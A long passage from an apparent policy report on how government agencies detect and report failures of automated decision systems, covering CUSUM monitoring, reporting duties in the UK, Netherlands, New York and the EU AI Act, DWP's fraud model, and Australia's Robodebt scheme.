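An agency takes longer to notice failures that affect a minority group. It needs to check about 1,190 cases from the group with the 6% rate, which takes 20 months if only 60 of the 600 cases it checks each month come from that group. Checking a larger share of the smaller group's cases would shorten this time.

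A large national system might reach 1,860 checked cases per group within days. By the time either system has enough cases for the test, about 37 people in the worse-treated group (2% of 1,860) will have received a wrongful flag that they would have avoided at the other group's rate. After that, each month of delay adds six such people in the small system, while a system that handles 1,860 cases per group a day adds 37 every day. Slow reporting and slow decisions therefore do the most harm in the largest systems, where detection could be quickest.

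Detecting large errors takes far fewer cases. Suppose HMRC had picked 100 of its early child benefit enquiries at random and resolved those first. If those claimants resembled the later ones, between 51 and 71 would probably have proved eligible. Even that imprecise result would have been more than enough to justify a halt before the October expansion.

### Checking every month

If an agency runs the test every month and raises the alarm the first time it finds a difference, the risk of a false alarm grows well beyond the 5% for a single test. With a fresh set of cases each month, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Testing the accumulated total each time lowers the risk because the data overlap, but ten such tests still bring the probability to about 19%. An agency that tracks three measures in ten groups makes 30 comparisons a month and should expect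 one or two false alarms every month, even if nothing is wrong.

Sequential methods are designed for repeated checking. One of the simplest is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. The agency chooses an acceptable and an unacceptable rate of wrongful flags, here 4% and 6%, and keeps a running score. Each wrongful flag adds 19 points, every other case subtracts one, and the score never falls below zero. The weights reflect how likely each result is at 6% compared with 4%. The logarithm of 0.06/0.04 is 0.405 and that of 0.94/0.96 is −0.021, so their sizes are in a ratio of about 19 to 1.

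At the acceptable rate, every 100 cases include on average four wrongful flags, which add 76 points to the score, while the other 96 cases subtract 96, so the score tends to drift down by 20 and stays near zero. At 6%, it tends to rise by 20 for every 100 cases. The agency raises the alarm when the score reaches a fixed limit, and it can check the score after every case without any further statistical correction. Standard approximations give the following results for a system with 300 checked cases a month.

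| Limit | False alarms if the rate stays at 4% | Average time to an alarm after a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | One every 6 months | 1 month |
| 200 points | One every 6 years | 2½ months |
| 300 points | One every 60 years | 4 months |

These times are shorter than the six months in the earlier example mainly because CUSUM here compares one group with a fixed standard. Comparing two groups takes longer because chance affects both rates. The method also assumes that the agency learns promptly whether each flag was wrong. If appeals take five months, the signal is delayed by about that long.

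An agency should base the acceptable error rate on a test before launch, on officials' decisions in the same kind of case, or on a judgement about how many errors the public should have to tolerate. It must not base the rate on the system's early results. OxRec was faulty from its first day, so an agency that treated the first year as normal would have built the fault into its standard.

### A false alarm or a late one

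The choice of limit depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With 300 cases a month, lowering the limit from 200 points to 100 triggers the alarm about a month and a half earlier and spares about nine people a wrongful flag, but it also causes two false alarms a year instead of one every six years. If a false alarm means that two analysts spend a week rereading files, and a wrongful flag means that a family loses its income for months, the lower limit is easily worth it. It is probably not worth it if a wrongful flag means only one extra letter.

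A system 100 times as large needs a higher limit. A limit of 100 points would produce a false alarm about every two days, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. A limit of 300 points would produce a false alarm about every seven months and still detect a real rise in less than two days.

Much of the fear of false alarms comes from treating an alarm as a decision to stop the system. Stopping a benefit system by mistake can be very expensive, but rereading 50 recent files takes little work, so an agency can set a low limit for the rereading and a higher one for a formal report. A particular person needs to be required to act when the score reaches the higher limit. A workable rule might require the head of the analysis team to send the agency head a written report, with the log attached, within five working days if the score reaches 200 or the monthly checks stop arriving. Whether the report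 should also go to a minister or the legislature is a separate choice.

Before a system starts, its operators have to agree on a limit beyond which warnings must be investigated, because almost any single warning has an innocent explanation. HMRC attributed the extra calls about child benefit to the growth of its exercise. This was a reasonable guess, but without an agreed limit, nobody had to test it.

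## Reporting duties: who must be told, by when, and who must answer

A reporting duty is a legal or policy obligation to give certain information to a named recipient by a set time. Without one, a warning about a system may stay with the team that runs it. A duty's effect depends largely on its terms, which set what triggers a report, who receives it, how soon it is due, whether the public can see it, and whether the recipient must answer.

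### Five choices

A date, a threshold or an incident can trigger a report. Everyone can see when a yearly report is missing, but yearly reports are slow. If one covers the year to the end of March and appears in mid-July, a fault that begins at the start of that year goes unreported for more than 15 months. A threshold, such as the CUSUM limit of 200 points, can prompt a report within days, but only about things the agency measures. An incident trigger also covers surprises, but someone has to recognise the incident. It would have produced no report about OxRec's swapped formulas for seven years. When an agency reports only thresholds and incidents, its silence may mean that the system works or that nobody is checking. A yearly report that has to give the latest error rate, even when it is good, removes that doubt.

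An agency head or minister can order a change, so sending the report straight to them removes most of the reporting delay. But they may have approved the system and have reasons to hide its faults. Regulators and auditors are more independent and usually have more technical staff. A legislature can question the minister in public, change the law or withhold money, but its members have little time and few specialists. Sending the same report to two recipients takes almost no extra work and makes it harder for either to suppress it.

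A short deadline means the report will be incomplete, and a long one means more people are harmed while the agency investigates. Drafters can avoid much of this problem by requiring a brief notice within days and a full report later.

Publication lets affected people, lawyers and journalists check the agency's account. The case against publication is strongest in fraud detection, where details of a model may help people avoid being caught. Officials may also write less candidly for the public than for their minister. An agency can often address both concerns by publishing the results and keeping the model's rules confidential.

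A duty to respond requires the recipient to publicly accept or reject the finding, with reasons, by a deadline. It is the only one of the five choices that directly affects decision delay. A deadline may encourage a hasty refusal or a vague promise, but after a prompt refusal the people affected at least know that they need to try another route, such as a court.

### Two months to answer a committee

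The British government has promised to reply within two months to reports from select committees, the cross-party groups in Parliament that examine departments and policies. This is a convention, and a late reply carries no legal penalty. Two reports from 2026 show how the convention works under strain.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), published on 3 June, examined the government's plans for digital public services and found that ministers lacked adequate data on what the public sector gets for the more than £26 billion a year it spends on digital technology. The government's reply was due by 3 August. In July a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, took office, and the government announced that it would abolish the department responsible for the subject. Three other departments were to share its work, according to the committee's notice of a hearing,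 *Machinery of government changes* (2026). The committee then lost most of its formal remit. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that it would officially cover only the Government Office for Science.

The committee, now renamed, announced the reply on 22 October, 11 weeks after the deadline. The government may have sent it earlier, because committees do not always publish replies promptly. For example, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Investing in the UK economy* (2026) on 7 June and received the government's reply 40 days later, on 17 July, but took another 96 days to publish it. The summer break and the reorganisation may explain much of this delay, but a deadline for ministers does little for the public if the committee has no deadline for publishing the reply.

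The content of the digital government reply matters more than its date. In the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), the committee described several kinds of answer:

- The government agreed to develop a strategy for reducing its dependence on a few suppliers, and promised an action plan by the end of 2026 for a taskforce on outdated computer systems.
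- It declined to name the departments and public bodies that had not adopted basic data hygiene practices.
- It said its financial systems could not produce yearly figures on digital spending, and that it would consider improvements "over time".
- It neither committed to using a break clause in a health data contract with the American firm Palantir nor ruled it out.
- It did not engage with the recommendation to appoint a chief digital officer at the highest civil service grade.

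Only the first two items give the committee something definite. The promise about spending figures has no date, so nobody can say when the government has broken it. A stricter duty would require the government to answer each recommendation separately, giving its decision, its reasons, the responsible official and, if it accepts, a completion date. If the government could not yet answer a question, it would have to give a date for a further reply.

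The government did not answer the other report in time. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. Its examples of harm included the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counted 20 recommendations in the report. The government's reply was due on 14 November. Three days later, campaign groups and academics told the prime minister in a letter that no reply had appeared. Open Rights Group later published the letter as *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also records that the deadline passed without any commitments.

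Two months is a short time for a new government to settle its position on major legislation, especially when several departments have to agree. It is long enough to answer the easier recommendations and say when the others will follow. But two months is too long to wait for a reply to a finding that a system is making wrong decisions now. The system in the first section's example makes 500 wrong decisions a month, so it would harm 1,000 more people before the reply was due.

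### A yearly report on a fraud model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance before their first regular payment. DWP uses a machine-learning model, trained on past fraud cases, to score these requests and send the riskiest to an official, who approves or refuses them.

The Public Accounts Committee pointed out in *The Department for Work and Pensions' Accounts 2021–22* (November 2022) that such a model could obstruct some groups' access to benefits. DWP had already studied the question, but the results were inconclusive and it had not published them. The committee recommended a yearly report to Parliament on how data analytics affected vulnerable claimants and groups protected by equality law. The legal charity Public Law Project objected in *Poor transparency in automated systems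 erodes public trust, Commons committee warns* that a yearly report did not go far enough.

The useful figures took almost three years to arrive.

| Date | Event | Months since the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | The committee recommends a yearly report | 0 |
| October 2023 | DWP promises a first assessment in its next accounts | 11 |
| July 2024 | The accounts give a general assurance without results | 20 |
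| July 2025 | DWP publishes an assessment with its findings | 32 |

Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, promised the committee in a letter that the assessment would give a view on any bias detected, whether it matched expectations, and what DWP had done about it (Schofield 2023, *TM26*). A minister repeated the date in a parliamentary answer in April 2024 (Maynard 2024, *Social Security Benefits*). The accounts then stated only that the results did "not present any immediate concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment. DWP withheld the analysis, saying it would help fraudsters understand the model, according to Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

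DWP met its deadline with this report, so it would have passed a check on punctuality alone. It also had information about fairness. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* describes an earlier National Audit Office report, which found that DWP was running a fairness analysis every week. Public Law Project later used freedom of information law to obtain an 11-page analysis, which showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Such disparities may be small or have a legitimate cause, but members of parliament could not judge this from a sentence of reassurance.

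### What the department eventually published

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups by the share of their requests that the model marks as high risk, and by the share of those high-risk requests that an official then refuses. For each measure, DWP divides a group's share by the largest group's share and calls the difference notable if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

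The two ratios have to be read together. Suppose the model flags 100 of every 1,000 requests from the largest group, and officials refuse 30 of them. In another group it flags 150 of every 1,000, and officials again refuse 30. The second group's flagging ratio is 1.5. Its refusal ratio is 0.67, because officials refuse 20% of its flagged requests, compared with 30% in the largest group. In the second group, 120 of every 1,000 requests go through an extra check and are then approved, compared with 70 in the largest group.

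DWP's model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, though officials were no more likely to refuse the non-UK nationals they checked. DWP found the same pattern in some age groups and concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for those age groups. Claimants under 35 were flagged more often than those aged 35 to 44 and were also refused more often when checked, which DWP took as a sign that the model was finding real fraud.

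That reading depends on the officials being right, because the second measure counts their refusal as proof that the flag was correct. If officials wrongly refuse one group more often, the model will look more accurate for that group than it is. DWP guards against one cause of such errors by mixing flagged requests with randomly chosen ones and not telling officials which is which. It would still need to have a sample of the refusals decided again to know how many were wrong.

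In 2023 Schofield wrote that DWP was using three protected characteristics and adding more, but the 2025 assessment measured only one, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions. It also compared couples with single people, and claimants who reported an illness with those who did not, but neither comparison matches a characteristic defined in equality law.

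DWP decided to keep the model running and retrain it. It had a reasonable argument, since the typical legitimate request the model flagged took only one day longer than one that passed automatically, and the model found high-risk requests about three times as efficiently as random selection. But the assessment sets no date for the retraining and no disparity threshold for suspending the model.

Legislators also needed to know how much money the model saved. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Schofield told MPs in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that officials then refused. DWP paid £800 million in advances in 2024–25 alone. A small saving may still justify a cheap check, but Parliament had been asked for years to accept the disparities without this figure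 to weigh them against.

### Secrecy and the next model

In a parliamentary answer, *Universal Credit*, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) refused to publish the results of its trials, saying that fraudsters could use the information. This is a serious argument against revealing which details of a request raise its score, but a weaker one against publishing how often the model flags each age group. DWP described such differences in 2025, which suggests that it could have done so a year earlier. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* reports that DWP also went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

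The same campaign group obtained internal documents showing disparities in several models that were still on trial. The 2025 assessment covered only the model for advances, the one DWP was using at scale, although the committee's original recommendation had referred to data analytics in general. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing another model, which selects existing claims for review. If DWP reports on this model at all and keeps to its usual calendar, the first figures would appear in July 2027. It would be better for DWP to report on a new model when a trial on real claimants starts, and again before any expansion. HMRC's child benefit exercise went wrong between its pilot and its full rollout, and a yearly report could easily have missed that.

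It is harder to find out whether anyone read a report than whether it arrived, but in this case some people clearly did read it. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* describes how a later Public Accounts Committee returned to the subject and noted that its predecessor had raised it repeatedly. Persistent members and a charity with lawyers kept raising the question, but a less prominent system might not get such attention. The material also reached the public slowly. The Department for Work and Pensions (2025) wrote to the committee about the fairness assessment on 18 July 2025, and the committee published the letter on 4 September. A letter about the model's effectiveness from the Department for Work and Pensions (2026), dated 10 July, was published on 3 September. A committee could shorten the delay by publishing such letters when they arrive and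 setting the hearing date in advance.

But committees still favour yearly reports. Credit Connect's *DWP faces scrutiny over bank account check powers* says the Public Accounts Committee has asked for another yearly report, on how often DWP uses its new powers to obtain information from banks, and with what effect.

### The Dutch list of audit reports

Dutch ministries share an internal auditor, the Auditdienst Rijk. Every six months the finance minister sends parliament a list of the auditor's reports, with a short description of each and links to those already published. The list for the first half of 2026, the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Overzichten van de rapporten uitgebracht door de Auditdienst Rijk* (2026), went out on 2 November. Reports on it could therefore have been finished four to ten months earlier.

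Even then, members could not read all of the reports, because the ministers responsible had not yet published some of them. The finance minister promised to add the missing links to the government's website after publication. A member who wants to read one of these reports has to keep checking the website or ask for it.

The list is still useful because outsiders cannot request an internal audit report they have never heard of. Once a title is on the list, a member of parliament can ask the minister why the report remains unpublished. The list also takes little work to compile, since the auditor already knows which reports it has produced.

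The list of audits would work better with three more columns showing when the auditor delivered each report, the minister's deadline for publishing it, and whether the minister accepts the findings. Parliament currently learns that an audit exists but not whether anyone has acted on it. Because the list is long and covers every subject, parliament also cannot tell from it which audits concern a system that is harming people now.

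### New York's shrinking duty

New York State came close to a much stronger duty to inform legislators. Its LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government) became law in December 2024. As first signed, it required state agencies to assess certain automated decision systems before using them and at least every two years afterwards. Agencies had to send each assessment to the governor and the leaders of both houses of the legislature at least 30 days before the system started, which would have given legislators time to object while the system was easier to change.

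An amendment in early 2025 replaced this with narrower duties. Under the version in force, agencies must publicly list the tools they use in employment decisions, and the state's technology office keeps an inventory of AI systems. The law also protects public employees from some effects of automation.

The narrower law requires a list of tools, which gives legislators much less to act on than an assessment of whether a particular tool works. Someone in the legislature now has to pick a system from the inventory and ask for its error rate. The law does save agencies the time and money needed to assess every covered system every two years, and it avoids the risk of sending legislative leaders documents that nobody on their staff could evaluate. The act's title still refers to legislative oversight, so readers who rely on it, or on news coverage from 2024, will expect reports that agencies no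 longer have to send.

### Incident reports and assessments under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides its duties between providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and deployers, who use it. A public body that builds its own software can be both. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many that decide who receives essential public benefits or estimate a person's risk of reoffending.

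Three provisions matter most for getting a finding to someone who can act. They involve market surveillance authorities (the national regulators that enforce the act) and rights authorities (such as equality bodies and data protection authorities).

| Choice | Serious-incident report (Article 73) | Fundamental-rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Request for documents (Article 77) |
|---|---|---|---|
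| Trigger | A malfunction or incident causes serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law | A public body plans to use a high-risk system | A rights authority needs documents to do its work |
| Recipient | Market surveillance authority | Market surveillance authority | Rights authority |
| Deadline | Usually 15 days after becoming aware | Before first use | No fixed number of days |
| Publication | None required | A summary in an EU database, with exceptions for areas such as policing and migration | None required |
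| Required response | Appropriate measures within seven days | None | None |

The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is ten days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authority. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must inform the authorities responsible for protecting those rights.

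If these rules had applied to OxRec in July 2025, the regulator could have known about the faults within 15 days and would have had to act within another seven days. The probation service took seven months to pause the tool. This comparison assumes that the swapped formulas counted as a serious incident, which is debatable because a wrong risk score does not automatically breach anyone's fundamental rights. "Appropriate measures" may also not include stopping the tool. The deadlines start only when someone becomes aware of the problem, so the rules would not have shortened the seven years before that.

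In the impact assessment, the public body must describe how it will use the system and how often, which groups the system may affect and how it could harm them. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body must notify the authority of the results, but the authority does not have to approve them or reply. A public body could therefore describe a poor plan accurately, submit it and start using the system.

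The rights authority can also take the initiative by requesting documents. If these do not settle whether the system has breached fundamental-rights law, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. Such a test could have helped in the dispute over OxRec's neighbourhood score, where the probation service went five years without measuring possible discrimination. But the rights authority must first know about the system and suspect a problem.

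Most of these duties have not yet taken effect. Amendments agreed in 2026 moved the start date for high-risk uses listed in the act, including those in welfare and criminal justice, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The incident-reporting duty depends on the same high-risk category, so in practice it will have little effect on these systems before then. High-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

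For systems already in use when the high-risk rules start, the act generally applies only after a significant design change. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring unchanged systems into compliance, which is why the Dutch inspectorate gave August 2030 for OxRec. A public body can therefore run an old high-risk system for more than two and a half years after new ones must comply. The delay gives agencies time to replace or document software that its vendor may no longer support. It also exempts, until then, the systems most likely to have started without any such assessment, and may tempt an agency to postpone a redesign that would make the rules apply sooner.

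### Telling a regulator or telling a legislature

None of these three EU provisions requires anyone to inform a parliament. Sending the details to regulators makes sense because they can read confidential documents, employ specialists and, in many cases, order a correction without waiting for a political debate. A legislature that received every incident report would struggle to pick out the serious ones.

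A British case shows the drawback of relying on a regulator's assurance. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) protects the rights of EU citizens and some other Europeans who settled in the UK before it left the EU. It looked into DWP's model for advances, which flags non-UK nationals more often. DWP discussed its fairness assessment with the regulator and pointed it to published documents, including a transparency record for the model and a National Audit Office report. In August 2026 IMA (2026) announced that it was satisfied that DWP had effective safeguards against unnecessary bias. The conclusion may well be right, but claimants and legislators who read the same documents took no part in the discussions, so they cannot easily tell how far it rests on what DWP said there.

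A legislature can supervise a regulator without receiving confidential material. It needs to know how many incidents agencies reported, which systems they concerned, when the regulator learned of each one, what the regulator ordered and when the agency complied. A half-yearly list like the Dutch one could include this information, and each case could stay on it until the agency has corrected the system. If a fault is still producing wrong decisions, the minister should hear about it on the same day as the regulator, since the next list may be months away.

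## How warnings were kept from ministers and watchdogs: Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments that ran from 2015 to 2019. Government lawyers questioned its central method in late 2014, before it had produced any debts. The detection delay was therefore zero. Correction took more than four years, and throughout that time people in government had grounds to think the method unlawful.

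Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, now called Services Australia, paid benefits and designed the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and the law behind it. Most of what is known about their dealings comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes that heard 115 witnesses and made 57 recommendations.

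### A year's wages spread over 26 fortnights

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earned in each fortnight. Employers report wages to the tax office for a longer period, sometimes the whole financial year. Robodebt's software divided the reported sum evenly among the fortnights in that period and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income unless they supplied better evidence.

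Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, loses her job, and claims benefit for the next six months. She correctly reports that she has no income. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 that year. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
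| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment each fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Apparent debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to A$6,435, even though she owes nothing. If her employer had given the exact dates of her job, the software would have spread her wages over the right six months and found no debt, but employers only had to give the financial year.

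Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. The department had used it before Robodebt, in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. Officers had examined about 20,000 files a year in which tax data and declared income differed, and asked employers for details where necessary. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year, with as little work by officers as possible.

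The scheme shifted the burden of proof to recipients. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department asked people to explain earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Its staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online. Some people logged in and confirmed their yearly total, which was correct, but the software then averaged it and raised a debt. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected to average the income of most people in the full scheme.

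### A warning that disappeared between two documents

In late 2014, in-house lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and policy staff there added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the Royal Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed the legal advice to Human Services at the time. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, describes an assistant director at Human Services who was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with policy or legal staff. A director there shared her reservations but felt he had no time to stop.

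The substance of the advice reached ministers. On 12 February 2015 Human Services sent a paper about the proposal to Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, and to the minister for human services. The paper noted Social Services' view that the law would have to change. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments would work on the necessary changes. The warning had taken about three months to reach a minister in writing, faster than in most cases.

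By 3 March officials had drafted a proposal for cabinet that no longer mentioned averaging. The draft stated that the scheme needed no new legislation and would not change how the department assessed income. Yet it still proposed 866,857 reviews, and the estimated savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission concluded that nobody closely involved could have believed that officials had dropped averaging from the scheme.

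Cabinet's expenditure committee approved the proposal on 25 March. It was one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio, so the committee had to rely on officials to point out legal problems. But officials had a reason to avoid the subject, because making averaging lawful would have required parliament to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years before. The Royal Commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition. The package was meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

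The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services as they prepared the proposal. Those officials worked for the department whose lawyers had raised the objection, so they were best placed to insist that cabinet hear about it.

### The pause and the ombudsman

Human Services launched the online version nationally in September 2016. By the end of the year, recipients and the press were complaining about inaccurate debts, and some critics suggested that averaging was unlawful. In January 2017 the department paused the scheme to fix problems recipients had met during the rollout. The government could have reconsidered averaging then, but the department used the pause to improve the process around it. The Australian Government's *Government Response* quotes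 the Royal Commission's conclusion that Robodebt's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" became apparent at the beginning of 2017.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation on its own initiative. The Royal Commission gave this account of how Social Services dealt with it:

- At a meeting on 16 January 2017, its officials did not tell the Ombudsman's staff that the 2014 legal advice existed.
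- In February the Ombudsman asked for any legal advice on averaging. Social Services replied with a document that combined the 2014 advice with new advice from 2017, which was incorrect and which a lawyer had written under pressure.
- The covering explanation stated that the 2014 advice concerned an earlier version of the scheme, which Human Services had since adjusted. This was false.
- The department kept back the instructions it had given its lawyers in 2014, which would have shown that the scheme was the same.

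The anti-corruption commission found that one senior official at Social Services, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

Deception is only part of the explanation, because the Ombudsman now had the 2014 advice. Two opinions from the same department supported different conclusions, which was a good reason to ask an independent lawyer, but the acting ombudsman did not. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports the Royal Commission's view that he had failed to confront a fundamental issue in the investigation.

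The Ombudsman's report came out in April 2017. According to the anti-corruption commission, the Ombudsman found the scheme consistent with legislation and policy. The Royal Commission read the report as avoiding the legal question, and held that this silence gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". Either way, the department could answer its critics by pointing to an independent investigation, and the scheme resumed. Thirty-one of the 38 months between the national launch and the end of averaging as sole proof came after the report. An investigation that leaves out the main question can therefore do more harm than no investigation, and an ombudsman who has not examined whether a scheme is lawful should say so prominently.

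### A review nobody received and rulings few people read

Early in 2017 Human Services also hired the consulting firm PwC to help with operational problems. PwC had largely finished its final report by June, but the department paid the rest of the fee without receiving the report or changing the contract. The Royal Commission attributed this to an instruction from the department's head, Kathryn Campbell. The anti-corruption commission later demanded documents from PwC, and none of the eight that PwC produced recorded such an instruction. The commission found that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Because the report was about operations, it might not have addressed the legal question, but without it the Ombudsman, parliament and later managers had one less source of information.

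People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed decisions by federal agencies. A successful appeal settled one person's debt but left the method in place for everyone else. The tribunal had no system for publishing its first-level welfare decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn that an argument had worked. Inside government, senior officials relied on someone to recognise an important ruling and pass it up to them. The Royal Commission recommended that both departments set up or maintain systems for alerting senior officials to significant rulings, and that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings. It also recommended training government lawyers on their duty to pay due regard to the tribunal's decisions.

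The Royal Commission named two more bodies that had presented no real obstacle to the scheme. They were the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which regulates privacy, and the Office of Legal Services Coordination, to which departments must report significant legal issues. This reporting duty was already in place, but it relied on the department with the problem to decide that the problem was significant.

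Even the head of Human Services could not easily settle whether the scheme was lawful. In 2018 Renee Leon, who by then led the department, raised her concerns with its chief counsel, but the scheme continued into late 2019.

### Two months after the Solicitor-General's advice

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior barrister, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income.

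| Warning | Date | Months until averaging ended as sole proof |
|---|---|---|
| In-house legal advice | November 2014 | 60 |
| Paper to ministers | February 2015 | 57 |
| Pause after public criticism | January 2017 | 34 |
| Ombudsman's report | April 2017 | 31 |
| PwC's largely finished report | June 2017 | 29 |
| Solicitor-General's advice | September 2019 | 2 |

The Solicitor-General considered essentially the same question as the in-house lawyers had in 2014, but his opinion was much harder to set aside with a second opinion from a junior colleague. Litigation also put pressure on the government. Albanese recalls in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* that lawyers had started a class action in 2019 and that the Federal Court ruled against the government late that year. It is therefore impossible to tell how fast ministers would have acted on the advice alone.

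Robodebt took far longer to stop than its faults took to detect, the reverse of the Dutch probation case, where detecting the errors took far longer than pausing the tool. Better software tests, which OxRec lacked, would have done little about Robodebt, because its software did roughly what its designers intended. It did have ordinary bugs too, such as counting the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name.

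### Debts, refunds and compensation

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023) gives 433,000 victims and more than A$750 million wrongfully recovered from 381,000 of them. The average debt was therefore about A$4,000, and those who paid lost an average of almost A$2,000. The government's statement on the day of the Royal Commission's report put the number of people affected higher, at more than 500,000.

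Some of these people had probably received too much benefit, since a difference between tax data and declared income can be real, but averaging could not show which ones. The result of the formula that multiplies decisions by an error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Every debt that rested only on averaging was unlawful, so the error rate by the legal standard was 100%. The share of people who owed nothing was lower, but measuring it would have required payslips that many people no longer had.

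The existing debts remained after the practice ended in November 2019. In 2020 the government settled the class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The prime minister apologised in June of that year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. Cancelling all these debts meant giving up some money that people owed, but the government avoided having to reconstruct hundreds of thousands of old pay records, and recipients did not have to prove a second time that they owed nothing.

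LSJ puts the refunds at more than A$720 million and the compensation at almost A$112 million. Services Australia paid the compensation in late 2022, three years after averaging ended, to around 400,000 members of the class action, an average of roughly A$280 each. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* calculated that 54% received less than A$300 and a quarter less than A$50. Those sums look small beside the harm, since the department had used debt collectors, reduced people's current benefits and taken their tax refunds. The Independent reports that a later settlement was the largest in Australian history, exceeding the previous record of A$500 million for survivors of the 2009 bushfires in Victoria.

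### Two corruption findings and four people cleared

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in July 2023, but the anti-corruption commission decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints, the inspector who supervises it found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. An independent delegate reconsidered the referrals and called for a full investigation in February 2025. A deputy commissioner led the investigation and heard the six and 33 other witnesses in private over 35 days.

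The anti-corruption commission made its findings against Withnell and Wilson on the balance of probabilities. It did not refer either of them to prosecutors because a criminal court could not hear key admissions they had made during the investigation, and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The commission published its conclusions about 11 years after the cabinet proposal and nine years after the Ombudsman's investigation.

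The other four were Campbell, Morrison, Catherine Halbert of Social Services, and Annette Musolino, the chief counsel of Human Services. In a confidential chapter, the Royal Commission had made serious findings against all four about the cabinet proposal, the Ombudsman's investigation, the PwC report or legal advice. The anti-corruption commission reviewed that evidence, gathered more documents, questioned each of them again, and found that none had engaged in corrupt conduct. It did not set out to judge the scheme as a whole, so its conclusions do not show that their decisions were good. But an account of the 2023 findings against these four people is incomplete without the result of this later, narrower investigation.

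Intentional deception helps to explain what happened with the cabinet proposal and the Ombudsman's investigation. No one has established corruption in the fate of the PwC report, the legal discussions of 2018 or the handling of tribunal rulings, yet those warnings also failed to stop the scheme. Punishing dishonest officials would not be enough. Governments also need a way to pass on warnings that works even when officials are merely busy, loyal to a minister's savings target, or unsure whether the matter is theirs to raise.

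### What has changed, and what is still a proposal

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cabinet proposals must state whether they need a change in the law | In force |
| Guidance against leaving unwelcome legal advice in draft | In force |
| Publication of tribunal decisions with significant legal conclusions | In force |
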